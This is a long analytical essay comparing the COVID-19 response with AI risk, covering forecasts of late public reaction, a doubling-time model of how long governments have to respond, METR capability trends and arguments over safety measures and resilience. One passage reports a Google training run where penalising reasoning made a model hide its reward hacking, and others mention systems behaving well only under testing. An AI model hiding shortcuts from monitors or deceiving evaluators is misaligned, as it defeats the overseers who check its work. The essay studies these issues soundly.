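The computer scientist Wei Dai was more pessimistic than Krakovna, who had said that a slow takeoff would go badly unless institutions improved. He didn't expect them to improve. He predicted that AI risk would become a partisan issue and that a dangerous AI system would easily find human "allies" to obstruct the response. He thought competent institutions would then require deep reforms of democratic politics, which somebody would already have made if they were easy. *How humanity would respond to slow takeoff*, an essay that draws on the whole pandemic, also predicts misinformation and partisan division once AI affects everyday politics. AI has many supporters, and masks and vaccines divided Americans by party even though the virus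 had none.

### The reaction that forecasters missed

In *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks*, Sammy Martin accepted most of Krakovna's account of poor preparation but asked why so many gloomy forecasts had been wrong. He thought the forecasters had failed to anticipate a strong late reaction. He called this the Morituri Nolumus Mori effect, after a joke in a Terry Pratchett novel that means "we who are about to die don't want to".

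He based this on several failed predictions. On 19 March 2020 the economist Robin Hanson warned against expecting much from governments that copied only the surface of China's policy, but within two months countries from New Zealand to Germany had suppressed their first waves by copying parts of it. Behavioural scientists advising the British government were nearly certain that people wouldn't obey a strict lockdown, but compliance was "higher than expected". Government modellers thought London would run out of intensive care beds, but it didn't. On 1 March Wei Dai predicted 190 to 760 million deaths worldwide, with half the world infected.

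Dai's forecast is weaker evidence than the others. Half the world is about 3.9 billion people, so his range implies that 5 to 20 percent of them would die. Early reports had greatly overstated how many patients needed hospital care. Martin estimated that the fatality rate would have been around 2 percent even if hospitals had been completely overwhelmed, which would mean about 78 million deaths. Much of the error therefore came from the virus being milder than the early data suggested, not from how anyone reacted. Martin acknowledged the problem but replied that it doesn't affect predictions about what governments would do or whether people would comply. Those forecasts support his claim better, although he collected them afterwards, while looking for surprises.

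Martin thought planning would add to the effect of this reflex. Fear alone kept the reproduction number near 1, but European lockdowns lowered it to between 0.6 and 0.8, and Wuhan's much harsher lockdown lowered it to about 0.4.

For AI, he imagined a couple of years in which warning signs slowly accumulate, safety researchers raise the alarm and officials say there is nothing to worry about. Then attitudes suddenly change and governments ban or restrict AI development, either just in time or just too late. This requires enough warning for attitudes to change, reliable information about the current danger, and enough trust between people to agree on what it means. People must also be able to grasp the threat. Fear of infection is old and may draw on instincts such as disgust, whereas nobody has ever faced a misaligned AI system that could defeat its makers.

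A reader of the essay raised a more serious objection. Staying at home in March 2020 protected the person who did it as well as other people, so selfish and public-spirited people behaved alike without having to coordinate. But refusing to use a misaligned AI system doesn't make a person much safer from it. There is therefore no obvious equivalent of Sweden's voluntary caution, and governments would have to do nearly all of the reacting themselves.

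Another reader doubted that a late ban would last. If it limited the computing power that developers could use, researchers would look for algorithms that needed less, and a few such improvements might be enough if AI were already close to the dangerous level. On that view, a ban might delay dangerous AI by a few years at most.

*Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (Schubert, 2016) described this forecasting error before the pandemic. It defined sleepwalk bias as the tendency to underestimate how much people will do to avoid a disaster they can see coming. For example, Marx expected the ruling classes to fail to avert revolution, and many people expected computers to break down in the year 2000. Schubert thought such mistakes happen because extending a trend is easier than working out how people will respond to it. Forecasters also confuse predictions with warnings.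 A warning that disaster will come unless people act can be correct even if they act and prevent it.

His readers answered with cases in which people really did sleepwalk, including the First World War, the sinking of the Titanic and the 2008 financial crisis. Schubert then listed conditions that make this more likely:

- the disaster arrives too fast for people to react
- it is unclear or hard to observe
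- voters can see it, but it matters less to them than more immediate concerns
- the people who need to act are in conflict, or each hopes to benefit from the others' efforts
- the problem is technically harder than it first seemed

By the middle of March 2020, COVID-19 met few of these conditions. It was spreading fast, but over weeks, and overcrowded hospitals made it impossible to ignore. Each country could also reduce its own deaths without waiting for the others. AI could meet all five. Schubert named advanced AI as a danger that people might fail to observe, and competition between companies and countries is already intense. The bias he describes is a good reason to distrust any forecast in which nobody reacts, but his conditions suggest that people are less likely to react in time to AI than they were to the pandemic.

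### What separated good responses from bad ones

Jan Kulveit and Gavin Leech, who had both worked on the 41-country study of restrictions by Brauner and colleagues, proposed that the lessons of COVID-19 would fit crises with four features: the crisis unfolds over weeks or years, governments have some role, people can see at least part of the risk, and the general public is involved. The lessons would fit a gradual takeoff in which governments struggle to understand events but still have options, rather than an AI system that escapes from a laboratory and becomes overwhelmingly powerful within hours.

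Kulveit considered the sudden version less likely than some of his readers did. He described other paths, such as companies handing more and more of their decisions to AI systems, or a hacking system causing a major disaster that the world then reacts to. His experience advising during the pandemic made him moderately hopeful about those cases. The early responses of Taiwan, New Zealand, Vietnam, Iceland, Australia and Czechia were much better than the typical response, but still seemed achievable elsewhere.

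He thought some countries did better partly because someone who understood the problem was advising their leaders when they became alarmed. Experience of SARS, technical capacity and a government able to carry out many measures quickly also helped. So did the degree to which people trusted institutions rather than the wisdom of their neighbours. For AI, he expected good advice and technical capacity to be easier to get and SARS to be irrelevant, and he thought trust and the ability to govern could be either better or worse.

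A critic replied that the good responses offer little hope if they depended on advantages that won't exist for AI. The critic also considered the pandemic an easier test, because most people can understand roughly how infection works, and good masks and closed borders are cheap compared with anything likely to restrain AI. Kulveit disputed the claim about understanding, since many people had been badly confused about exponential growth and some policymakers still were after a year of the pandemic. He added that COVID-19 killed people but didn't threaten states, some of which became more powerful. If leaders came to see AI as a threat to the state, they might respond faster than they did in 2020.

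Counting the countries that responded successfully to COVID-19 can't settle this disagreement. But AI researchers could prepare in advance to give good advice at the right moment, and this would take few resources.

### Where a virus and an AI system differ

David Manheim, a researcher on catastrophic risks, makes the most systematic case against the comparison, arguing that biological risk is an unhelpful analogy for AI. He discusses biological dangers in general, including weapons and laboratory accidents, but most of what he says applies to COVID-19.

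Manheim first compares what each danger can attack. A pathogen attacks bodies, which change very little and have evolved defences over a very long time. AI could attack bodies too, but it could also do harm through computer networks, power supplies, financial markets, courts and elections. Few of these systems were built to withstand such an attack, which is a reason not to rely on reacting after harm begins. Before COVID-19 vaccines, almost everything governments did was a way of keeping people apart, and this worked on every chain of infection. A government facing several kinds of AI failure at once would have no single measure that worked on all of them, except perhaps switching off or restricting the AI systems themselves.

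Harm from AI may also fall unevenly. In February 2026 the AI entrepreneur Matt Shumer published a widely read essay comparing the moment to February 2020, when a virus was spreading overseas and few people were paying attention. Om Malik, in *Living in the Petri Dish of the Future* (2026), found that comparison the most interesting part of the essay. Coogan, in *AI Is Not Covid*, replied that anyone could catch the virus, whereas new coding systems would transform some jobs and leave others, such as a surgeon's or a teacher's, much as before. Shumer and Coogan were arguing about work, but Coogan's point also applies to catastrophe. Uneven harm is easier for a society to absorb and gives more people time to adjust, but it is also easier for people who aren't affected to ignore.

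A virus adapts as mutations that help it spread become more common, but it can't plan around a health ministry's next move. People who misuse AI can study the safeguards and try to get round them, and a sufficiently capable misaligned system might behave well under testing and badly afterwards. Trial and error depends on measures continuing to work, or at least failing visibly, so an opponent that hides its successes undermines it.

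Researchers can partly offset an AI opponent's ability to adapt, because they can copy the system, run it thousands of times and examine its internal workings, which no one can do with a human conspirator. Barnett suggested, for example, making many slightly altered copies of a model in the hope that an honest one would expose the deception of the rest, though he didn't claim that any such method was foolproof. On balance, an opponent that can adapt still makes reactive policy riskier, and the risk grows as systems become more capable.

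Another large difference is that AI has benefits, whereas nobody wanted the virus. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, objected to Shumer's comparison mainly on these grounds. Both belong to the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation. They described a father who used an AI system to research his son's life-threatening illness and find experts, and hospital researchers who use AI to pick out urgent messages from patients. They see AI as an opportunity and think a pandemic mentality would lead legislators to restrict it and people to miss what it offers.

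If AI's expected benefits are real, a false alarm does more harm than it seems to, because society loses useful systems along with dangerous ones. That is a reasonable argument for waiting until the danger is clearer, but the same benefits also make a late reaction harder. By the time a serious danger appears, hospitals, businesses and armies may depend on the systems, and the developers will have money and customers to help them resist restrictions. Restaurants and airlines also opposed pandemic rules, but they wanted to return to ordinary business, and no industry depended on the virus for its income. AI developers do have a commercial reason to fix failures that customers notice, but much less reason to fix dangers that customers can't see.

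Countries also had more to build on when COVID-19 arrived than they have for AI. They had earlier research on coronaviruses and vaccines, health services that could redirect part of an enormous annual budget, and rules on reporting diseases. Manheim estimated that the entire effort to manage AI risks involved a few thousand people and perhaps tens of millions of dollars a year, with no standards for reporting incidents and no body to receive the reports. The part about reporting is now out of date, since the European Union's AI Act and a 2025 Californian law require the largest developers to report serious incidents. But AI still has nothing comparable to a century of epidemiology. CSER considers natural pandemics arguably among the global catastrophic risks that societies are best prepared for, and regards knowledge and governance of emerging technologies as much less mature. A government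 that improvised on AI as governments did in 2020, without comparable science to draw on, would probably do worse.

Detection looks easier for the virus as well, since laboratories soon had a test for it. No test reliably shows that an AI system has aims its developers didn't intend. A company could also discover a dangerous capability before anyone outside knew about it, and might have commercial reasons to keep quiet. The most powerful AI systems are easier to locate, however, because they come from a small number of known developers. A government would know where to inspect them, whereas in January 2020 nobody knew where all the infected people were. This helps only if governments obtain the right to inspect before they need it, and it helps less once a developer has published a model for anyone to download.

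Shah's best argument that AI risk is easier to handle than pandemics is that people can prevent it by deciding not to build an AI system. Krakovna replied that people can prevent some pandemics too, by limiting contact with wild animals that carry viruses and making laboratories safer. Shah agreed, but thought these measures could only make pandemics rarer. He was confident enough in this difference to argue that if alignment turned out to be impossible, people could coordinate not to build very powerful AI.

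The difference in the prospects for prevention is real, but it supports preparedness over reactive policy. Preventing a dangerous system means acting before it has done any harm, so the better the prospects for prevention, the stronger the case for preparing. Prevention may also need much wider agreement than a pandemic response. New Zealand could protect its own people by closing its borders while other countries made mistakes, but a careful AI developer's restraint would not protect it if a careless competitor released a dangerous system. Arnold expected several companies to have similar technology shortly before the decisive moment, some as careful as New Zealand and others not.

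### How much one pandemic can prove

The COVID-19 record can support a prediction of success with AI as easily as a prediction of failure. The pessimistic argument is that if governments failed at a familiar danger with well-understood remedies, they will certainly fail at a stranger one. This has some force against anyone who expects good preparation for AI by default. But Shah pointed out that humanity reduced COVID-19 deaths to a fraction of what they could have been, so someone reasoning only from the overall result should expect it to prevent the worst effects of AI too. He didn't believe this argument himself, but offered it to people who thought the pandemic's failures were enough to predict failure with AI.

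The same facts can support different explanations of what went wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, has used the pandemic as an example of general government failure. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, saw in it a specific wariness of new technology, which slows down vaccines and nuclear power and might one day slow down AI. Ngo's critics answered that a world so wary of technology would hardly have tolerated experiments that make viruses more dangerous. A single case isn't enough to show which explanation is right, because both were constructed to fit it.

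More cases would help only if they were a fair sample. Schubert's examples of disasters averted and his readers' examples of disasters that happened are just the ones people remembered. *How humanity would respond to slow takeoff* tries to avoid this problem by treating the pandemic as one instance of a general rule that crises usually end near the middle of the range of possible outcomes. It concludes that people should give less weight to both extinction and utopia. But as a reply to it points out, if most possible outcomes for AI are fatal, the middle one is fatal too, and nobody can infer the range for AI from how a pandemic ended.

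Comparisons between very different things can still be useful. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons and nuclear power, and found that much of the comparison's value didn't depend on close similarity. The nuclear case gave researchers concepts for describing rivalry between states, examples of policies that had failed, and evidence that governments had once seriously discussed very ambitious proposals. One was the Baruch Plan of 1946, a US proposal for international control of nuclear technology. The Soviet Union saw it as a way to preserve American dominance and rejected it, and some researchers take this as a warning about any AI agreement that would lock in one country's lead.

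The pandemic is a useful but limited comparison for AI risk. It provides examples of warnings that officials understood but didn't act on, and of public behaviour that experts had thought impossible. Because nearly 200 governments faced the same virus, it also shows how much institutions can differ under similar pressure. It can't provide a probability that the world will handle AI well, and the more careful participants in the debate didn't claim that it could. Krakovna said COVID-19 had changed her view of AI risk only slightly, and Martin acknowledged that the strong late reaction might be specific to this pandemic, though he doubted it.

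Their two accounts are compatible. Governments prepared badly for COVID-19 and then reacted strongly, and they could well do the same with AI. The outcome would then depend on how much time people have between becoming alarmed and losing the ability to repair the damage. Most societies had enough time with COVID-19. They may have much less with AI, especially if the danger keeps growing while governments respond, but listing similarities and differences cannot establish how much less.

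## Models of a danger that grows while the response is being worked out

Simple models can show what determines how long a society would have between its first serious AI failure and one it couldn't recover from. Political scientists were arguing about the theory behind the policy of learning from mistakes long before many people worried about AI.

### When trial and error works

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the classic case for trial and error in *Searching for Safety* (1988). His opponents wanted proof that a new technology was harmless before anyone used it, a policy he called "trial without error". Wildavsky thought nobody could supply such proof, because people learn most of what they know about a technology by using it. Forbidding errors would therefore stop people from trying anything, and that also does harm, as when patients die waiting for a drug. One of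 his illustrations was jogging, which raises the risk of a heart attack during the run but lowers it the rest of the time, so someone who avoids the risk also loses the protection.

Wildavsky contrasted anticipation, which means predicting and preventing dangers, with resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover. He preferred resilience for most dangers because a society that spends heavily on the disasters it predicts has less left for unexpected ones. He accepted anticipation where people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it.

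The philosopher Robert Goodin had already objected, writing about nuclear power, that trial and error makes sense only if the errors are likely to be small and people can quickly recognise and correct them. Wildavsky thought this demanded knowledge that only trials could provide. Both had a point, and together their arguments suggest when trial and error works. People have to notice the error, survive it, learn something from it that applies to the next case, and correct course faster than the threat grows.

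That last condition rarely applies, because most dangers don't grow while people study them. For example, a drug doesn't become more poisonous while a regulator reads the trial results.

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a related problem, now known as the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. He gave the example of a British royal commission in the 1900s that thought the car's most serious problem was the dust it raised from untarred roads. Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that people can correct cheaply and looking hard for signs of error. He didn't expect better forecasting to solve the problem. His remedy is also a kind of trial and error,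 but people have to prepare for it by keeping the technology easy to change.

### Two kinds of growth

COVID-19 infections doubled every few days in the first wave, far faster than any measure of AI progress. The danger to each infected person changed far less than the number of infections, even as new variants appeared.

The size of the population limited the damage COVID-19 could do. If an outbreak of 1,000 infections doubled every three and a half days, it would reach all 67 million people in the UK after 16 doublings, or about eight weeks, and then stop because nobody would be left to infect. A real epidemic slows down sooner, as people become immune. At the fatality rates of 2020, the country would survive even if everyone were infected, and governments could reverse the growth much sooner by bringing the reproduction number below 1.

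The number of AI systems in use is growing, much as infections spread, but the harm that one failure can do may be growing too. When a simple chatbot goes wrong, it gives one person bad advice. An agent with access to a company's servers can do far more damage, and a system that helped run a power grid could do more still. Nobody has shown that this harm would level off before it became too great to recover from. Restrictions wouldn't easily reverse it, because even if every developer stopped work tomorrow, the existing systems would be as capable as before, and copies of the published ones would still be on people's computers.

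### A worked example

The following model is only an illustration. Let H0 be the harm done by the first visible failure, and let C be the harm from which there is no recovery, measured in the same units. Suppose the worst harm that a single failure could do starts at H0 and doubles every d months. After t months it is

H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/d)

This reaches C when 2^(t/d) equals C/H0. Taking the logarithm to base 2 of both sides, which counts the doublings needed to get from H0 to C, gives the deadline:

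T = d × log2(C/H0)

The response lag, counted here from the first failure, has to be shorter than T.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reports in its update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months. This section uses 3.6 months as d, although the figure measures capability and not danger. The response must then arrive within about 36 months (nearly ten doublings) if the first visible failure does a thousandth of the harm C, or within about 12 months (3.3 doublings) if it does a tenth.

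Making the first failure a hundred times smaller therefore only triples the available time. Nobody knows C, but that also matters little, because a society that could survive twice as much harm as assumed would gain only one doubling time, or 3.6 months. Errors in d matter far more, because the deadline is directly proportional to d.

By the same arithmetic, the worst possible AI failure would grow by about 70 percent in the nearly twelve weeks that Britain took to lock down in 2020, which might be tolerable. If the response required a new law that took two years, the worst failure would grow about a hundredfold. Only the historical record can show how long governments actually take to act on AI warnings.

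The deadline is optimistic in one way, because it assumes that the first visible failure was as bad as it could have been at the time, and most accidents could have been worse. If the same system could have done ten times as much harm with worse luck, 12 of the 36 months had already passed when people noticed the problem.

### How much the doubling time can tell us about danger

METR measures the time horizon of AI systems. Its staff estimate how long each task takes a skilled person, then find the task length at which a system succeeds half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

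Being able to do longer tasks surely makes some kinds of harm easier, but nobody knows how much easier. If the worst harm grows as task length raised to some power k, it doubles every 3.6/k months. The deadlines double to 24 and 72 months if harm grows only with the square root of task length (k = 1/2), and halve to 6 and 18 months if it grows with the square (k = 2). Neither value of k is unreasonable.

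METR's own estimates of d also depend on the period. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January, put the doubling time at about 196 days for 2019 to 2025, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Here are the deadlines for those figures, along with two slower rates chosen only for comparison:

| Doubling time | Basis | First failure at a tenth of C | At a hundredth | At a thousandth |
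|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 months | METR, models since 2024 | 10 months | 19 months | 29 months |
| 3.6 months | Kinniment and colleagues | 12 months | 24 months | 36 months |
| 4.3 months | METR, models since 2023 | 14 months | 29 months | 43 months |
| 6.4 months | METR, 2019 to 2025 | 21 months | 43 months | 64 months |
| 12 months | assumed | 40 months | 80 months | 10 years |
| 24 months | assumed | 6.6 years | 13 years | 20 years |

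At the slowest rate, reactive policy looks quite safe. Governments could pass a law, find that it was bad and replace it several times over, but at the fastest rate they might get only one attempt.

The doubling time seems fairly reliable as a measure of software skill. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis while allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. The horizons themselves were less certain, and one plausible kind of error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This is reassuring for the worked example, since T depends on the growth rate and not on the horizon's level.

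Doubts about such fast growth are better founded outside software. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a recent acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have targeted these subjects, and computers can check the answers, which makes training easier. Skills that can't be checked this way may be improving more slowly. The fast doubling times are therefore most plausible for cyberattacks, which mostly involve programming, and less plausible for harms that require laboratory work or years of dealing with people.

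Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks the trend exaggerates even AI's usefulness in research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's chart with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own work. At a success rate of 80 percent, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If those ratios stayed constant, d would be unchanged. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October 2026, which would mean a longer d for real work. Four months of data from one company is thin evidence, but the conditions were closer to those in which harm would happen.

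The more basic complaint is that capability has no natural unit. *General capability* (Lewis 2026) points out that one degree Celsius is always the same amount of extra heat, while no AI score has steps of equal size. Claims that AI is improving exponentially, or that it has stalled, may therefore partly reflect the choice of scale. Harm has usable units, such as deaths or money, so in principle someone could measure d for harm directly. But that would need a series of increasingly large failures, and a society that waited for them would have used up much of its time to respond.

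The doubling time may not stay constant either. In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), the researcher Tom Davidson considers whether better AI systems will speed up AI research enough that progress keeps accelerating. He thinks this feedback has become more likely, because AI labour had already roughly doubled the speed of progress without a shortage of computing power for experiments. But he still finds it plausible that such a shortage will slow progress later, and he thinks runaway acceleration is far from inevitable.

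The deadline depends heavily on the assumption that d is constant. If each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, starting from 3.6 months, the 36-month deadline shrinks to about 23 months. If each takes 10 percent longer, the deadline extends to about 57 months. In the accelerating case, the doubling times add up to a finite total of 36 months, so the worst possible harm would pass any level of C within three years, although no real quantity grows like that forever.

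### Jumps, and failures that nobody sees

People have time to see what is coming when the worst possible harm grows smoothly. A sudden jump by a factor J shortens the time left by d × log2(J). With a doubling time d of 3.6 months, a tenfold jump removes 12 months, which is all the time a society would have had if its first failure did a tenth of the harm C.

Progress in software does come in steps, because developers release models one at a time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes one such step. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours, and its successor, released two and a half months later, reached about twelve. At a steady 3.6 months per doubling, that increase would have taken four and a half months. The step therefore left about two months less to respond, which is only a nuisance. But Cotra, who works at METR, warned against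 taking the twelve-hour figure literally, because few tasks were long enough to test such a model. The 95 percent range for the new horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the data couldn't rule out either almost no progress or a jump of more than tenfold.

Some apparent jumps in AI time horizons may come from the scale used to measure them. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that those taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. A system's horizon can therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 with little improvement. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours is also a tenfold increase, but it is much harder. Recent horizons are far above the 2 to 30 minute range, so this can't explain the latest jumps.

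The evidence from 2025 favoured gradual growth. Ryan Greenblatt (2025) writes in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had thought there were reasonable arguments for expecting very fast progress that year from much larger training runs. Progress was somewhat faster than before, but without any very large jumps. This supports reactive policy less than it seems to, because harm can increase suddenly even when capability grows gradually. For example, an AI system that can carry out nine of the ten steps in an attack may do no damage on its own until a small improvement lets it complete the last one.

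Anything that hides small failures also delays the response, because in the model the response starts at the first failure that people see. If failures between a thousandth and a tenth of C went unnoticed, governments would lose 24 of their 36 months before they began to respond.

An accident at Google shows how this can happen. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. One sign is reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in training by taking a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the written reasoning as well. The model mentioned its shortcuts less often, but it didn't take fewer of them.

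Cheng (2026) quotes the details from Google's safety report in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the course of training, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent, while words about hacking in its reasoning fell by 61 percent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Mentions stayed about constant in a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

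If the signs of hacking track the real number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end. The number the model mentioned fell from about 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. Someone who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would have seen a modest improvement while the total grew by about a quarter.

The run was small and not part of any model that Google released. Google also found the problem, and cites it as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Trial and error worked to that extent because researchers could examine the solutions and compare them with the reasoning, which is much harder when nobody can check a task's result. COVID-19 did not pose an equivalent problem, since no policy against it made diseased lungs look healthy.

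A company can also see failures that nobody else can. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR, an outside evaluator, unusual access to evidence on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. A government relying on published evidence might therefore start its response later than the company did.

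### Could safety measures make the worst failure worse?

In the worked example, a smaller first failure leaves more time to respond. This seems to imply that postponing the first failure could do harm. *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, a philosophy paper by Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, defends an argument of this kind and presents it as a puzzle, in which plausible premises lead to a conclusion that almost nobody accepts.

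Their example is a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up she asks for chalk, which will improve her grip. The chalk can't prevent the fall, so all it does is let her fall from higher up, where she may die instead of breaking a few bones. Anyone who knew this should refuse to hand it over. The argument about AI has the same form:

1. A safety failure will happen.
2. The more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
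3. With safety measures, AI is expected to be more powerful when it first fails than it would be without them.
4. People shouldn't do things that they expect to make matters worse.

It follows that people shouldn't provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. They don't object to sterilising surgical instruments or checking aircraft, because those precautions don't help the instruments or aircraft become more dangerous.

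In the worked example, where d is 3.6 months, a measure that delays the first failure by a year and does nothing else makes that failure about ten times worse. It also shortens the time between the failure and the point of no recovery by a year.

Cappelen and colleagues consider three families of replies. One, which they call optimism, rejects the first premise and holds that safety can improve faster than danger. They give several reasons to doubt this. Safety always depends on fallible people and devices, such as regulators, programmers and off switches. Near-perfect safety is also much harder to achieve than good safety, just as hitting the centre of a dartboard is much harder than hitting the board, while causing damage takes no precision. If developers used AI to improve safety, the balance between harm and protection would fluctuate, and a brief period in which harm outweighed protection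 could be enough for a catastrophe.

These are reasons to expect some failure eventually, but they don't make one certain, and the argument depends heavily on certainty. Suppose a safety measure delays the failure by a year and also gives some chance of avoiding it altogether. If danger doubles every 3.6 months, the measure reduces the expected harm only if the remaining chance of failure is below about 10 percent. If danger doubles once a year, a chance below 50 percent is enough. The paper's conclusion therefore depends on how fast danger grows, which nobody has measured, and someone who acted on it would be leaving thousands of people exposed based on a guess.

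The replies that Cappelen and colleagues group as holism accept that safety measures make the first failure worse, but also count what happens afterwards. In one version, a mild first failure may teach people nothing, while a more serious one might force them to change. Cappelen and colleagues answer that if safety measures make things worse on one climb, they make things worse on every climb. This is their weakest answer because it assumes that one fall doesn't affect the next, and SARS did affect how Taiwan handled COVID-19. They concede in a note that a serious first failure might end all climbing for good, and that they have no decisive argument against this hope, though they find it naive.

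Another version of holism says that AI's benefits could outweigh even a final catastrophe, which Cappelen and colleagues regard as a reckless gamble. The last argument involves a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000. If someone can save only the village, the first attack to succeed will be the larger one on the town, yet saving the village is obviously right. Cappelen and colleagues agree, but they doubt that AI resembles this case, because nobody can be sure that a final disaster will happen whatever people do. They add that apparent safety might attract investment and bring the disaster forward.

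The remaining family, mitigation, rejects the second premise. Someone who can't stop the climber from falling can still put a net below her. Cappelen and colleagues don't object to ordinary measures of this sort, such as developing an antiviral drug against a virus that an AI system is about to release. But they worry that mitigation will also change when failures happen. When harm grows exponentially, more variation in the timing raises the average harm, even if the average timing stays the same. If a failure is equally likely to come one doubling time early or one doubling time late, the average harm is 25 percent higher than if it came on time, because the late failure does twice the harm and the early one does half. They do approve of fixing handles to the rock, because handles make a fall less likely and the climber can grab them on the way down.

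The argument is compatible with stopping the climber at four feet. Limits on how powerful AI systems may become, or how quickly, would reduce the height of the fall, and Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on some kinds of AI research and restrictions on hardware as possible consequences of their view. The argument weakens the case for measures whose main effect is to let developers release stronger systems with more confidence. It is a useful warning about that kind of safety work, but a poor reason to wait until something goes wrong.

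### Small failures first and better defences

People who favour reacting to AI risk can accept the formula but dispute its inputs. If capability grows gradually and systems fail often, the first visible failure should be very small. If it comes at a millionth of C, the deadline is about six years even with d at 3.6 months, and many more failures would occur in that time, each a chance to correct course. On this view, there is little reason to worry about a first visible failure at a tenth of C, because people would have had to miss thousands of smaller ones. The main ways such a large first failure could happen are hidden failures and sudden jumps in capability.

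Suppose that defences also grow, so that the harm a society can absorb doubles every r months. The danger then gains on the defences at the difference between the two growth rates, so the effective doubling time is 1/(1/d − 1/r). If d is 3.6 months and defences double every 7.2 months, the effective doubling time is 7.2 months and the deadlines double. If defences grow as fast as the danger, the worst failure never reaches C and there is no deadline.

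The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the best-known argument for expecting something like this. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they recommend resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risk. They think AI changes the world when people put it to use, not when a laboratory first achieves something. Organisations have to build products, change how they work and deal with regulation, all of which takes time. In slides of the same title, Narayanan gives the timescale of AI's transformative effects as "over decades". If danger depends on deployment in this way, the bottom rows of the table apply, and there is time for trial and error.

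Narayanan and Kapoor don't rely on slow adoption to limit misuse, however. In a later essay, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they acknowledge that an attacker doesn't have to wait for any organisation to adopt AI. The danger from misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability, and they cite the history of computer security as a reason for hope. Tools that find software flaws automatically have outperformed unaided people for years. Anyone could use them freely, including attackers, yet they became a standard part of defence, partly because defenders have better access to the systems they are testing. Early internet worms did billions of dollars of damage, and teenagers brought down leading websites. Society responded with safer browsers, better ways of distributing software fixes and payments to people who reported flaws, without restricting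 who could own a computer.

This is Wildavsky's argument with a modern example, and it is persuasive for harms of that size. But slow adoption also hurts defenders. Narayanan and Kapoor name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as poorly defended, and these organisations take the longest to adopt anything new. An attacker's d may then be a few months while a hospital's r is several years, and in that case the defences hardly change the deadline. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves say that the transition won't be smooth by default. Narayanan is more optimistic in his slides, where he says of catastrophic risk that there is work to do "but we're on track".

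They are wary of the alternative, which they call extraordinary intervention: measures that restrict activity before there is evidence of harm, burden companies instead of the people who misuse their products, or bypass the normal process of making laws. Controls on nuclear weapons could work because a bomb needs hard-to-obtain enriched uranium. AI has no such bottleneck, they argue, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. To keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, governments would have to restrict more and more. They also recall that the United States tried to limit encryption software in the 1990s and had to give up, after which encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

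In the worked example, a restriction that delays a danger by 3.6 months is worth as much as doubling the harm that society can absorb. Which is better depends on the cost of each, and a country can do both. Narayanan and Kapoor think early testing of new models could give defenders useful time, and they mainly object to treating the delay as a solution. A society that relied on restriction alone would be badly exposed if someone found a much cheaper way to train models.

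For biological attacks, they suggest checking orders for synthetic DNA, tracking dangerous materials and paying trusted experts to look for gaps in these defences. These measures would also help against attackers who didn't use AI. They are less suited to loss of control, where the danger comes from the AI system itself and there may be no outside supplier to check. In their original essay, they warn that drastic measures against superintelligent AI would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, but whether it will is the point in dispute.

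This kind of resilience also has to be built mostly before an attack begins. Hospitals need secure computers, for example, and DNA suppliers need a screening system. Narayanan and Kapoor think governments have neglected such work because it takes new laws, money and cooperation between many agencies, while the president can restrict a few companies with just an order. They doubt that the US federal government is good at the harder task, and they could point to little concrete federal action in their essay.

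## Surveys and behaviour: when public concern produces a response

In March 2020 many people began staying at home before anyone ordered them to, and government orders were easier to enforce because much of the public already agreed with them. Similar alarm about AI might get a law passed in weeks that would otherwise take years. Polls show that many people worry about AI, but so far most of them worry more about other things.

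### How much people did on their own

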